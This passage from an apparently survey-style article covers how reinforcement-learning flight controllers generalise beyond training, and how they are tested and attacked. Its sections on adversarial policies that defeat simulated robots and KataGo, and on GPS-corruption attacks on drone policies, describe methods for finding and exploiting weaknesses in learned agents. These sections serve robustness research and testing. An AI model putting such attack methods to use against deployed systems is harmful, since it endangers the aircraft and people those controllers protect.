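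The generalist trains on 96 tracks at once. The training program replaces a track when the policy has stopped improving on it, which it judges from the last 600 rewards on that track. It calculates Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, between the rewards and the order in which they came. This is 1 if the rewards rose steadily, −1 if they fell steadily, and about 0 if they had no trend. The probability of replacing the track is then

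$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 1000\rho^2}$$

A track whose rewards show no trend is certain to be replaced. The probability of replacement is 9 per cent with a correlation of 0.1 and 0.4 per cent with a correlation of 0.5. A track with falling rewards is also less likely to be replaced, because the policy's performance on it is still changing. A typical run replaced about 3,000 tracks.

### What the 7.4-fold improvement measures

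Green and colleagues describe their generalist as 7.4 times better at generalising than the earlier method. This is the ratio of the generalist's score, 0.1652, to the earlier method's, 0.0222. On each test track, a policy gets zero if it fails and otherwise one divided by its fastest lap time in seconds, and its score is the average over all tracks. A policy that finished every track with a fastest lap of 5 seconds would score 0.2, as would one that finished half the tracks with fastest laps of 2.5 seconds and failed the rest.

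Going by success rates alone, the generalist finished 29 times as many runs as the earlier method, not 7.4 times as many. The earlier method's two figures also seem inconsistent. If it succeeded in 2.4 per cent of runs, a score of 0.0222 would require laps of about one second, but its laps took at least 4.7 seconds. Green and colleagues presumably counted success differently for the two measures.

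On the same measure, training on 96 fixed tracks gave a score of about 0.10, more than four times the earlier method's. Replacing tracks on which progress had stopped raised the score by 10 per cent, while replacing tracks at random lowered it by 3 per cent. A small penalty on large weights seems to account for most of the remaining gain.

When Green and colleagues replaced the curve-based track generator with one that placed gates uniformly at random, the score fell by half, to 0.081. The comparison favours the curve-based generator, because it also produced 31 of the 40 test tracks (people designed the other nine). The generalist was therefore tested mostly on new tracks of a familiar kind, an advantage that the policy trained on uniformly random tracks did not have. The generalist still failed in about three runs out of ten. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet tested other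 families of track, moving gates or obstacles.

The generalist's versatility made it slower than the specialists on four well-known track designs. Green and colleagues put the difference at 14.5 per cent, but they calculate it as a share of the generalist's own lap time. Its laps were 9 to 37 per cent longer than the specialists', or 18 per cent on average.

They also found it 38 per cent faster than the policy from Wang and colleagues on three tracks. This result is harder to interpret because Green's specialists were also 40 to 56 per cent faster than Wang's on those tracks. Much of the apparent gain may come from a difference in the simulated drone or the test set-up rather than from better training.

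### Policies that memorise a track

The specialists' failures were not caused by difficult tracks. Green and colleagues took a specialist trained on a figure-of-eight and added one gate on the path it already flew. The drone passed through the new gate, then became unstable and crashed. Another specialist turned the wrong way at the first gate of a new track, because its training track had required a turn in that direction.

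The added gate did not change the path, but it changed the network's inputs, which include the positions of the next two gates. The network therefore received combinations of position, speed and gate location that had never occurred in training. The specialist had apparently learned one sequence of inputs and commands rather than a general way to fly through gates.

Repeated training can also erase earlier skills. Green and colleagues trained one policy on four tracks in turn, with 125 million steps on each. Every time the policy moved to a new track, its success on the earlier ones fell to zero and never recovered. DAgger, described earlier, avoids part of this problem by keeping the data from every round, and the generalist avoids it by training on many tracks at once. A team that retrains a controller only on its latest flights does neither, so it also needs to test the new version in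 the old conditions.

When the team continued training the generalist on a single track, it flew faster laps than a specialist trained from scratch. This further training took on average 23 per cent as many iterations as the specialist's training.

The generalist that used exact state data also flew a real drone. It completed six laps on each of the four well-known designs without a crash, and its laps took 3 to 11 per cent longer than in simulation. Motion-capture cameras measured the drone's position, and a workstation ran the network. These flights confirm that the policy could handle new layouts outside the simulator, at least with near-perfect information about the drone's position. None of the flights involved strong wind or a damaged drone.

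### A re-entry vehicle away from its usual starting attitude

Fabisch, Laux and colleagues (2026) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* that a policy robust to one change can be fragile to another. Their simulated vehicle descends from 93 to 10 kilometres, slowing from 7,378 to about 150 metres per second. The baseline is a conventional PID controller whose settings change with speed and air pressure. The researchers first trained reinforcement learning controllers from a single starting attitude, with the vehicle's mass, balance and flaps at their normal values.

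The best learned controller beat the baseline in those conditions. Fabisch and colleagues then shifted the starting angles by 1 to 10 degrees, and the learned controllers became considerably less stable than the baseline. They concluded that they could not guarantee stability without explicit testing, even for small shifts. Training had included random variation in the commands, but this did not replace practice from other starting angles.

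The order reversed when the flaps responded more slowly. The baseline's performance dropped sharply once the flaps' bandwidth, a measure of how fast they respond, fell from the normal 30 radians per second to below 14. The purely learned controllers performed better, although they had never trained with slow flaps. Fabisch and colleagues suspect that the random commands during training had a similar effect to unreliable flaps. If so, the robustness was an unintended by-product of training, and the researchers could not say exactly how far it extended.

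The researchers then randomised the starting attitude, mass, balance and flap response during training. Across 100 test settings, three purely learned controllers kept the vehicle within its safe angles for the whole descent in 98, 99 and 100 per cent of cases, compared with 79 per cent for the baseline. Hybrid controllers, which add a learned correction to the baseline's commands, did so in 93 or 94 per cent.

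The learned controllers made fewer large errors than the baseline but more small ones. Their median error in angle of attack was about twice the baseline's, while their 98th-percentile error was less than a third of the baseline's.

Those test settings came from the ranges the team chose for randomisation, so they mainly test whether training covered the planned conditions. Flap response may be a partial exception, since the team says it drew values from 25 to 30 radians per second to make training easier but tested values as low as 12.

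Fabisch and colleagues also tried choosing training settings according to difficulty or recent progress, but none of these methods beat random sampling. The re-entry problem has only eight varying parameters, and random draws cover them fairly well. Careful selection helped more in racing, probably because most random arrangements of gates make bad racetracks, but replacing tracks adaptively still added only 10 per cent to the score.

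### New winds and new faults

Chen and colleagues report some of the best results outside training conditions. Their glider uses dynamic soaring, which albatrosses use to gain energy by moving between slow air near the sea and faster air above it. In training, the wind changed with height but was the same everywhere at a given height. In testing, the wind's speed, its direction or the thickness of the boundary between slow and fast air also changed from place to place, and the glider still reached its target in over 95 per cent of flights.

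The test winds varied between 6 and 20 metres per second, the same range used in training, and the boundary's thickness stayed close to its trained range. At any one moment, the glider was therefore mostly in conditions covered by training, but the way those conditions changed along the route was new. Success fell when the wind varied over distances shorter than about 87 metres. Chen and colleagues calculate that the glider needs about that distance to turn round, so the limit may come from the aircraft rather than the policy.

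The glider also followed moving targets and tolerated sensor noise of up to 10 per cent. When the target was much further away than in training, the glider often ran out of time but usually stayed in the air. A success rate alone would not distinguish these timeouts from crashes, which are far worse.

The same study isolated the effect of the network's inputs by comparing policies that received positions and winds measured along fixed compass directions with policies that received them relative to the glider's own heading. When the wind came from a new direction, success fell to 0 per cent with compass-based inputs and stayed above 99 per cent with heading-based ones. Rotating the wind and the target together leaves every heading-based input unchanged, so the new direction gave those policies no unfamiliar inputs.

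In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Marquis and Farhood (2026) trained policies for a small simulated aeroplane whose ailerons or rudder could stick in one position. They then tested the policies on faults that changed over time, which were absent from training, although at each instant such a fault resembles a stuck surface. The policies also received a description of the fault, which a real aircraft would have to obtain from sensors.

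Marquis and Farhood compared two network designs under the same training set-up. One took the fault description as an extra input, and the other used it to adjust the network's internal calculations. The second performed better under the changing faults, especially rudder faults. Policies trained on the same range of conditions can therefore behave differently outside it.

Al Tasim and Sun (2026), in *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor*, gave a policy an estimate of the wind, which another network inferred from the drone's motion. In average winds of 4 to 12 metres per second, the policy tracked its path with 48 per cent less error than a conventional controller. In winds of 13 to 15 metres per second, which were absent from training, the policy's performance declined gradually, while the conventional controller failed. Since drag grows with the square of wind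 speed, a wind of 15 metres per second exerts about 56 per cent more force than one of 12.

But those wind speeds apply at a height of 10 metres, and the simulated wind strengthens with altitude up to a cap of 20 metres per second. A drone flying high at a wind setting of 12 may therefore have flown during training in winds as strong as some of those in the unseen tests.

### Expert judgement without a test

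Demir, Cilan and colleagues (2026) of Turkish Aerospace present a policy that returns a simulated jet trainer to level flight after a stall, a spin or another dangerous attitude in *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning*. They evaluated it mainly by asking the company's own specialists to compare it with a classical controller. The specialists preferred the policy, chiefly because it recovered faster.

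In one of the two recoveries the paper plots, the aircraft starts with its nose 45 degrees up and its wings banked 100 degrees. The policy levels the wings in about 6 seconds, while the classical controller takes 8. The policy reaches level flight in about 8 seconds, while the classical controller gets close to level flight but never reaches it. The policy first flies inverted to bring the nose down, which avoids the negative g-forces that would pull the pilot upward.

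Expert review was valuable because concern about negative g led Demir and colleagues to end training episodes when the force went below −2 g, which a reward for level flight alone would not have penalised. But they give no success rate, so it is unclear whether the policy fails in one recovery out of ten or one out of ten thousand. They also report no test with a heavier aircraft, a damaged surface or a faulty sensor. Training covered a wide range of starting attitudes, but an aircraft in a real upset may also have ice on its wings or a broken control, and two smooth recoveries and a favourable opinion are weak evidence of how the policy would perform in those conditions.

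### Quantity, variety and distance

The amount of training data is the weakest explanation for the difference in performance on unseen tracks. Green and colleagues trained their specialists and their generalist for the same 500 million steps, but the success rate on unseen tracks was 0.0 per cent for the specialists and 69.8 per cent for the generalist. The specialists and the policy trained with the method of Wang and colleagues had stopped improving after about 25 million steps. Training the generalist beyond 500 million steps did not improve it significantly.

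The variety of training conditions explains much more of the results. The re-entry controllers became reliable across a range of conditions once training included that range, and training on 96 tracks at once worked far better than training on one. But the variety has to be of the right kind, since varying a small drone's thrust by 30 per cent in training did not help with a drone that had nearly twice the thrust.

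Most of the remaining pattern is explained by how far the network's inputs were from those in training, rather than by how different the scene looks to a person. An extra gate on a familiar path caused a crash, although it looks like a trivial change. Wind from a new direction looks like a large change, but it made no difference to a policy with heading-based inputs. Policies did best when the test rearranged familiar situations, as with the new racetracks, the uneven winds and the changing faults.

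This pattern does not always hold. The first re-entry controllers coped with slow flaps, which were outside their training range. None of these studies varied quantity, variety and distance separately in the same task, so the ranking rests on comparisons between different aircraft and algorithms. No one yet has a reliable way to calculate in advance how far beyond its training conditions a policy will work. The drone that passed every moving gate at 0.6 metres per second showed no obvious sign that it would fail most of its runs at 0.75.

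### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator can test a policy only on conditions that its developers programmed, even if those conditions were absent from training. Chen and colleagues model their glider as a single moving point with no shape, and the policy sets its bank angle directly. This glider cannot enter a spin or lose an aileron, so its success rate doesn't show how the policy would handle either. Randomising parameters such as the drag coefficient doesn't add physical effects that the simulator leaves out, like the air that a drone stirs up near a wall.

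Testing a policy in the same simulator it was trained in also hides any error in that simulator. The policy that Ferede and colleagues trained without variation crashed in 0.6 per cent of simulated runs on the drone it was trained for, but on the real drone it stopped passing through the gates within seconds. More simulated runs with the same settings would have measured the crash rate more precisely but would not have revealed the problem.

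Simulated success rates also depend on how often the engineers include each condition. Fabisch and colleagues drew their 100 test settings evenly from the chosen ranges, so a vehicle 20 per cent too heavy was as likely as one of normal mass. A real vehicle will usually be close to its planned mass, but it may have a fault outside the eight parameters. The success rate of 98 to 100 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a real re-entry would succeed.

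## Simulated contests and attacks by an adversary

The simulation experiments above changed the track, the wind or the aircraft, but none included an adversary looking for the policy's weaknesses.

### An opponent, a sensor attacker and a tester

An opposing aircraft can influence a learned policy only through the way it flies. It can turn, climb, slow down or fly straight at the learned aircraft, but the policy still receives the opponent's true position. An attacker who corrupts sensor readings doesn't need an aircraft. If a drone's satellite navigation (GPS) is wrong by 60 metres, even a good policy will steer the drone to the wrong place. A tester also looks for failures, usually by automated search, but works for the developer. The tester can have the network's weights and the simulator, and can crash the simulated aircraft as often as necessary.

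A defence against one of these adversaries may be useless against another. A policy that has fought a thousand skilled opponents in a simulator may never have received false position data, and learning to handle such data may not help it win dogfights.

### Self-play and league training

Much air-combat research still trains agents against scripted opponents because they are the easiest to train against. Dantas and colleagues tested simulated F-16s against an enemy with fixed rules, and list self-play against adaptive opponents as future work. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) describes the danger of training against fixed opponents. One version of its agent trained only against opponents of a fixed difficulty and won often, but mainly because it had overfitted to a single strategy.

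Self-play replaces the script with the agent itself. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Two copies of a policy fly against each other in many simulated contests. If the roles differ, as with a pursuer and an evader, each role has its own policy.
2. The training program adjusts each policy so that the actions that helped it win become more likely.
3. The updated policies fly the next batch, so each learner's opponent improves along with it.

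In this scheme, each policy practises only against the latest version of its opponent, so it may forget how to beat earlier ones. *AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this with two simulated drones. The pursuer tries to keep the evader within 3 metres and inside a 60-degree field of view, and the evader tries to get out of view. Against a simple scripted pursuer, the evader was in view 9.5 per cent of the time when self-play began and 4 per cent after 2,000 updates. After about 30,000 updates it was in view 12.3 per cent of the time, so it did worse against this pursuer than it had at the start.

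The pursuers also got worse at beating an older opponent. Tang and colleagues froze the evader from the 10,000th update and tested pursuers from different stages against it. The pursuer from the same stage kept it in view 73 per cent of the time in one training run and 71 per cent in another, but the final pursuers did so only 54 and 43 per cent of the time. Against their own current evaders, the final pursuers scored 91 and 79 per cent, so the training scores did not show the decline.

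*Fictitious self-play* addresses forgetting by saving frozen copies of the policies at intervals and drawing each training opponent evenly from this pool. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this wastes time on old opponents that are too weak or too strong to teach the agent anything. *Prioritised* fictitious self-play therefore picks difficult opponents more often. In the version that Tang and colleagues used, the probability of drawing opponent $i$ is

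$$p_i = 0.9\,\frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j} + \frac{0.1}{K}$$

where $f_i$ is the policy's recent failure rate against that opponent and $K$ is the number of opponents in the pool. With four opponents and failure rates of 60, 20, 20 and 0 per cent, the probabilities are 56.5, 20.5, 20.5 and 2.5 per cent. The last term keeps even a thoroughly beaten opponent in training, which helps prevent forgetting.

*League training* adds agents, called exploiters, whose only task is to beat the current main agent. When an exploiter finds a weakness, the training program adds a frozen copy of that exploiter to the pool of opponents, and the main agent has to learn to beat it. AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, learned this way.

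Training against sampled old opponents helped Tang and colleagues' evaders against the scripted pursuer, which had them in view 5 to 6 per cent of the time, compared with 12.3 per cent after plain self-play. But plain self-play performed best in both roles when the team averaged results over all their learned opponents. The ranking is uncertain because they had only two training runs per method, and it also changes with the choice of test opponents.

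### Exploitability

A win rate always depends on who the opponents were. *Exploitability* removes that dependence by comparing a fixed policy's worst possible result with what perfect play would guarantee:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v - \min_{\sigma} u(\pi, \sigma)$$

Here $u(\pi,\sigma)$ is the average result of policy $\pi$ against opponent $\sigma$, and $v$ is the value of the game, the average result that a perfect player can guarantee against any opponent.

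If a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the value of the game is 0, because a player who chooses each move with probability 1/3 averages 0 against any opponent. A learner that trains against 100 opponents who all play rock will learn to play paper every time, and will score 1 against them. An opponent who plays scissors will then beat it in every game. Its worst score is therefore −1, and its exploitability, which is the value of the game minus that worst score, is 1, the highest possible. Another 100 million games against the same 100 opponents would not change that.

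Plain self-play can cycle in simulated contests. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, training can replace a policy that always plays rock with one that plays paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the previous one in every game, so the results look like steady progress, but the fourth version is the same as the first. In fictitious self-play, the learner trains against the whole history of its past policies, and the shares of rock, paper and scissors in that history gradually approach a third each. That mixture has an exploitability of zero, although the latest policy on its own may still play only one move.

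The safe mixture only breaks even against the 100 rock players, whom paper beats every time. A developer who chooses between the two policies by win rate against the pool will choose paper, even though a newcomer can beat it in every game.

Engineers can't test a flight controller against every possible opponent, but they can freeze its policy and train an opponent to beat it. The opponent's success gives a lower bound on how exploitable the policy is. If the opponent fails, that is weaker evidence that the policy is robust, since a longer or better search might have succeeded.

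Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that freezing a policy simplifies the attacker's task. Because the victim no longer changes, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment and solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Freezing therefore helps attackers as well as safety assessors, since anyone with a copy of the policy, or a good imitation, can practise against it.

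### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The best-known contest between learned air-combat agents and a human took place in August 2020, at the three-day final of a competition run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency. DARPA had invited eight teams to build agents to fly a simulated F-16 in one-against-one dogfights, and had held trials in October 2019 and January 2020. In the final, the agents first fought opponents written by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which had built the simulation. They then fought each other, and the best four advanced to a knockout. The winner, from the company Heron Systems, also beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0.

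*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes the runner-up, built at Lockheed Martin. The agent had three policies, each of which could set the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times a second. One manoeuvred for a position behind the opponent, one took aggressive shots and one took cautious shots. A fourth network, the policy selector, chose among them ten times a second. The agent trained against itself and 30 different opponents, with more matches against the opponents that were harder for it to beat. In its own match against a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, it also won 5–0.

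Before the final, the team ran 100 simulated fights between the same agent and each of three opponents, with roughly equal numbers of favourable, unfavourable and neutral starting positions. The agent lost 15 fights to the team's first hierarchical agent, 16 to its own aggressive shooting policy flying alone, and 26 to its cautious one. Some of those losses must come from the unfavourable starting positions. Three later versions had a smaller total margin of wins over losses, so further development didn't bring steady improvement.

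Pope and colleagues also found that the same network's outputs differed by about one part in a million between graphics processors. At 50 commands a second, these differences grew until they reversed the outcome of some contests. The team responded by cutting the network's inputs to six decimal places and its outputs to two.

The contest left out much of what makes air combat difficult. The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, velocity, attitude and remaining "health", with no sensor noise. An agent did damage by pointing its nose at the opponent, within a cone 2 degrees wide, from 500 to 3,000 feet away, and did not have to hit it with a shell. A mid-air collision would have killed no one, and the two shooting policies learned to attack from every direction, including head on. The contest had no missiles, and *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical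 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also leaves them out of its simulated dogfights.

The agents still needed information about the opponent after they left the simulator. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) reports that the agent on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that has since flown live dogfights, received its data about the other aircraft from that aircraft rather than from its own sensors. An enemy aircraft would not provide this data.

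Five wins out of five are also limited evidence of how often the agent would win. If the bouts were independent, an agent that wins 80 per cent of the time would win all five about once in three attempts, and one that wins half the time would do so once in 32. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the result rules out only a true win rate below about 55 per cent. That figure applies to one pilot in one simulator, and doesn't account for differences between pilots or what a pilot might learn with more practice. Strand, Gorton and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)*, note that the predictable behaviour of simulated enemies in fighter training encourages pilots to exploit the enemies' weaknesses. The human pilot had little time to find such weaknesses in five short bouts.

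### Opponents that win without playing well

Gleave and colleagues tested how exploitable self-play policies were in games between simulated two-legged robots. These policies had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps against old versions of their opponents. The team then froze the policies and trained new opponents against them for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent as long.

In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47 per cent of games, and the new one won 86 per cent without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues effectively blinded the runner by giving it a fixed, false reading of the blocker's position. The blinded runner won 99 per cent of games against the new blocker, which showed that seeing the blocker had caused the runner to fall, but it lost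 78 per cent of games against the normal one.

Unfamiliarity alone did not explain the result. A blocker that moved at random and one that didn't move at all were both unlike anything in training, and each won less than 1 per cent of games. A policy can therefore pass many tests in unfamiliar conditions and still have a serious weakness, because random variation is unlikely to produce the few inputs that make it fail.

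Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's wins to about 10 per cent, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Training against both opponents reduced this loss, though the normal blocker still won 57 per cent of games, about nine points more than before retraining. Gleave and colleagues then trained fresh adversarial blockers against both retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first had. They won by tripping the runners instead, which suggests that retraining had stopped the attacks that worked by confusion alone.

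### Retraining Go programs against attacks

Those robots were not especially good at their games, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. Go programs are a better test because the best of them play far above human level. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Even amateurs could beat this opponent, but it led KataGo into blunders that a human would not make. Human experts learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help.

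KataGo's developer began adding positions from this attack to the program's training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others. The retrained KataGo no longer lost to the original attacker. But after further training against the new version, the attacker won 92 per cent of games with a slight variant of its old strategy. That training took 8 per cent of the computing used for the defence. Another attacker found an unrelated weakness and won 91 per cent of its games.

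Tseng and colleagues then put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and retraining. Afterwards, when it could look ahead a little, KataGo reliably beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, still won 81 per cent of games against it. Replacing KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a different type of network, did not help much either. A retrained attacker won 78 per cent of games against that version.

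These figures depend on how many positions the program examines before it moves. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games faced a defender that examined 512 positions per move, already enough for superhuman play. When the defender examined 4,096, the attacker's win rate fell to 4 per cent, and more training didn't raise it. The original attack had worked against the unprotected KataGo at 4,096 positions, so nine rounds of retraining made the program harder to beat. The attacker from the last round, which had used more computing, still won 42 per cent of games when the defender examined 65,536 positions.

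In almost all the successful attacks, the attacker captured a ring-shaped group of stones. These attacks look much alike to a human, and someone who has learned to stop one can stop the others. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular examples rather than the pattern they share. Similarly, the racing policies that memorised a single track crashed when one gate was added to it.

### Learned drones against unfamiliar opponents

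In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained pairs of small drones to race each other, rewarding them mainly for passing gates and finishing laps before the opponent. They then raced the resulting policy in simulation against three policies trained in other ways, with 50 races per pairing on each of four track layouts. It won 91 per cent of races on average, although it had not trained against these opponents.

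The policy fell below this average against some opponents. On the simpler track without obstacles, it won all 50 races against the conventional racing policy but only 62 and 66 per cent of its races against the other two. The researchers attribute many of the failures to opponents that collided with their drone or behaved erratically in ways it had not encountered in training.

Real races showed this more clearly, though each pairing raced only three times. One rival policy had transferred badly from simulation and lost to every other opponent. Against it, the new policy crashed in all three races, twice while clearly in the lead, and all three ended as draws. The rival had no strategy for making it crash. If poor flying can cause crashes by accident, an opponent trained to cause them might do so reliably, but Pasumarti and colleagues did not train one.

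Tang and colleagues flew their pursuer and evader policies on real drones ten times without a crash. The evader was in view 64 per cent of the time, the same as in simulation. But both policies came from the same self-play run, so the flights tested how well they transfer from simulation to reality, not how they respond to a new opponent.

Sun and Tan (2026), in *BVR Sim*, took a policy trained only on a simulated F-16 and had it fly four other aircraft types without retraining. It won 45.5 per cent of its long-range fights on average, although its low-level controller was adjusted for each type. This is useful evidence about unfamiliar aircraft, but it does not measure how the policy would cope with an enemy that had studied it.

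### False positions and other sensor attacks

In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance*, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) simulated delivery drones on routes that cross and merge. Each drone broadcasts its GPS position, and a shared policy controls whether it speeds up, slows down or holds its speed. At each one-second step, there is a probability, called the corruption rate, that readings with harmful errors replace the true ones. The errors can reach 60 metres in position, 2 metres per second in speed and 5 degrees in heading, and they can affect a drone's own position and its neighbours' at the same time.

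The team compared an ordinary policy with one that had also trained on corrupted readings. They counted near-collisions, meaning that two drones came within 100 metres of each other, and averaged over 100 episodes:

| Corruption rate | Ordinary policy | Policy trained on corrupted readings |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 25% | Near zero | Near zero |
| About 35% | Rising steeply | Near zero |
| 95% | About 18 per episode | About 5 per episode |

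Robust training did not noticeably harm performance when the readings were correct. This depended on a term in the training objective that kept the new policy close to the original on correct readings. Without that term, near-collisions were frequent even when no readings were corrupted.

Zongo and colleagues also prove a limit on the expected loss of reward:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\, Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}$$

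Here $R$ is the corruption rate, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, $Q_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the total reward, and $B$ measures how differently the policy acts on true and false readings. With the paper's discount of 0.99 and a corruption rate of 35 per cent, the fraction in front is about 35. The total reward can vary by at most $2Q_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only if $B$ is below about 0.0017, which requires the policy to make almost the same choices on true and false readings. The simulated results are therefore better evidence of the policy's safety than the theorem.

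The model's largest simplification is to treat each second's corruption as independent of the last. Real attacks on satellite navigation usually persist and produce errors that look plausible over time. Zongo and colleagues expect their policy's advantage to shrink against such attacks. The corrupted readings in training also came from a fixed attacker that targeted the original policy's weaknesses. The Go results are a good reason to test the robust policy against an attacker that targets its own weaknesses.

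*ARMOR* (2025) tested a drone controller under five types of physical attack. The controller completed 88 per cent of its missions on average and never crashed, while an ordinary learned controller crashed under false GPS signals. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) found that a policy trained only on synthetic disturbances kept steadier distances from obstacles when it received false GPS signals. It also compared the drone's apparent and actual distances from obstacles, because a drone can pass dangerously close to one without detecting it and still complete its mission.

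### Whether more varied opponents cure the weakness

Tseng and colleagues found that training a Go program against any fixed attack took little computing, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might leave nothing to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a pool of all three moves covers everything an opponent can play. Nine rounds may have been too few to build such a collection for Go. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defences, so a faster way of finding them would allow a much larger collection. Tseng and colleagues also suggest algorithms that aim directly at unexploitable play, which have worked for the board game Stratego.

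The case against repeated retraining is that after each round, the defender beat the attacks it had met but lost to a close variant. If a policy learns examples one at a time and the possible variants are practically unlimited, another round will still leave it vulnerable to other variants. Retraining can also worsen ordinary performance, as it did for the simulated runner.

The results so far support the pessimists about a handful of rounds of retraining, but there is little evidence about thousands of rounds against very different opponents. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a policy can learn the general idea behind a family of attacks, as human Go players do. Until someone shows that it can, a developer may reasonably claim that retraining makes a controller harder to attack, but not that it has removed the weaknesses.

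### How much carries over from Go to flight

Physics should make some attacks harder in the air. An attacking aircraft can't lie down in a contorted position, and it has to stay airborne and within its turning limits while it tries to confuse its opponent. It can also affect few of the policy's inputs. In Pasumarti and colleagues' racing network, only 6 of the 42 inputs describe the opponent. Gleave and colleagues found that attacks were much less effective in a wrestling game where the opponent controlled 15 of the victim's inputs than in one where it controlled 24. An enemy would also need access to the policy, or a good copy, to practise against it.

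However, Go also restricts its players, who may place only one stone at a time on a legal point. KataGo receives the exact board position and can search thousands of positions before it moves, and this search was its best protection against several attacks. The flight policies described here lack that protection because they compute each command from the latest readings without looking ahead. Their mistakes can also be more serious than a lost game, since an aircraft near the ground may have no time to recover. Corrupted sensors weaken the argument from physics further, because false position readings can show an aircraft turning more sharply than any real one could.

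The 81 or 92 per cent win rates from Go therefore cannot be used to estimate how often an enemy could defeat a learned pilot, but the method of testing can still be applied to one. Pope, Tang, Pasumarti and their colleagues all evaluated their finished agents against existing opponents. In the robot and Go experiments, that kind of test missed the weakness, which appeared only after researchers trained a new opponent against the frozen policy.

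## Flight experiments with small drones

Real flights expose a learned controller to conditions the simulator leaves out, and small drones make such flights affordable. The drones in the experiments below weigh between 32 grams and 2.6 kilograms. When a drone hits a gate, the team can often repair the drone, search the recordings for the cause and fly again. None of these drones faced an opponent trained to exploit its weaknesses, so the flights mainly test how controllers perform with unfamiliar airflow, hardware and sensor errors.

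### Swift and its residual models

In June 2022, a policy trained by reinforcement learning beat the lap times of three champion pilots on a track in Zurich. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) notes that the policy had the advantage of near-perfect position measurements from a motion-capture system and a shorter delay than the pilots. The racing drone Swift raced the same three pilots without motion capture. It had to estimate its position from its own camera and motion sensors. At racing speed, the images blur and the estimate drifts.

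Kaufmann and colleagues corrected the simulator with residual models to prepare the policy for these errors. They fitted the models to the 50 seconds of real flight described earlier. On those flights, the policy received the drone's position from motion capture, so errors in Swift's own estimate did not affect the policy's commands, but the drone still recorded that estimate.

The acceleration correction uses a table of 800 to 1,000 recorded moments and averages the simulator's errors in the five most similar in state and thrust. For example, if the simulator predicts 10 metres per second squared in a steep turn, and the real drone fell short by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 in those five moments, the corrected value is 9. Averaging works here because the acceleration errors were largely repeatable. For the more random errors in the drone's own estimates, the team fitted nine statistical models,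 one for each component of position, velocity and attitude.

Retraining changed only the control policy. The weights of the network that finds gates in the camera images stayed the same, so retraining did not improve Swift's vision. Swift also relied on more real data than the 50 seconds of flight, because the team had used other flights on the race track to fit the simulator's aerodynamic model.

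In simulation, Kaufmann and colleagues compared the retrained policy with an uncorrected policy, a policy trained with domain randomisation, and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed path. All four completed the track when the physics was simple and the drone received its exact position. With realistic aerodynamics or realistic position errors, only the retrained policy completed even one lap. The comparison favours Swift's retrained policy because the position errors in the test came from the same statistical models used to retrain it. When the other three methods also received these models, they completed more of the track but still did not finish it reliably.

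The pilots had a week to practise before the races. Swift then won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, and flew the fastest race by half a second. In total, it won 15 of 25 races. A competitor with an even chance in every race would do at least that well about 21 per cent of the time, so the results show that Swift was a match for the champions, but not that it was better.

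Swift raced on the track it had trained for, so the main change from training was the presence of another drone. It received no information about this opponent. Of its ten losses, four came from colliding with the opponent, four from hitting a gate, and two from being slower.

Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a human pilot can crash at full speed and still finish the race if the drone works. They had not trained Swift to recover from a crash. Swift's vision system also relies on the track looking as it did in training, so a change in lighting can make the system fail. Human pilots cope with such changes. The researchers suggest training the gate detector and the sensor-error models in more varied conditions.

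### Neural-Fly and changing wind

Swift's corrections are complete before takeoff, so they cannot follow a wind that rises during the flight. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, describe a controller that adjusts to the wind as it flies. Neural-Fly keeps a conventional controller and adds a learned estimate of the force that the conventional model fails to explain:

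$$f \approx \phi(x)\,a$$

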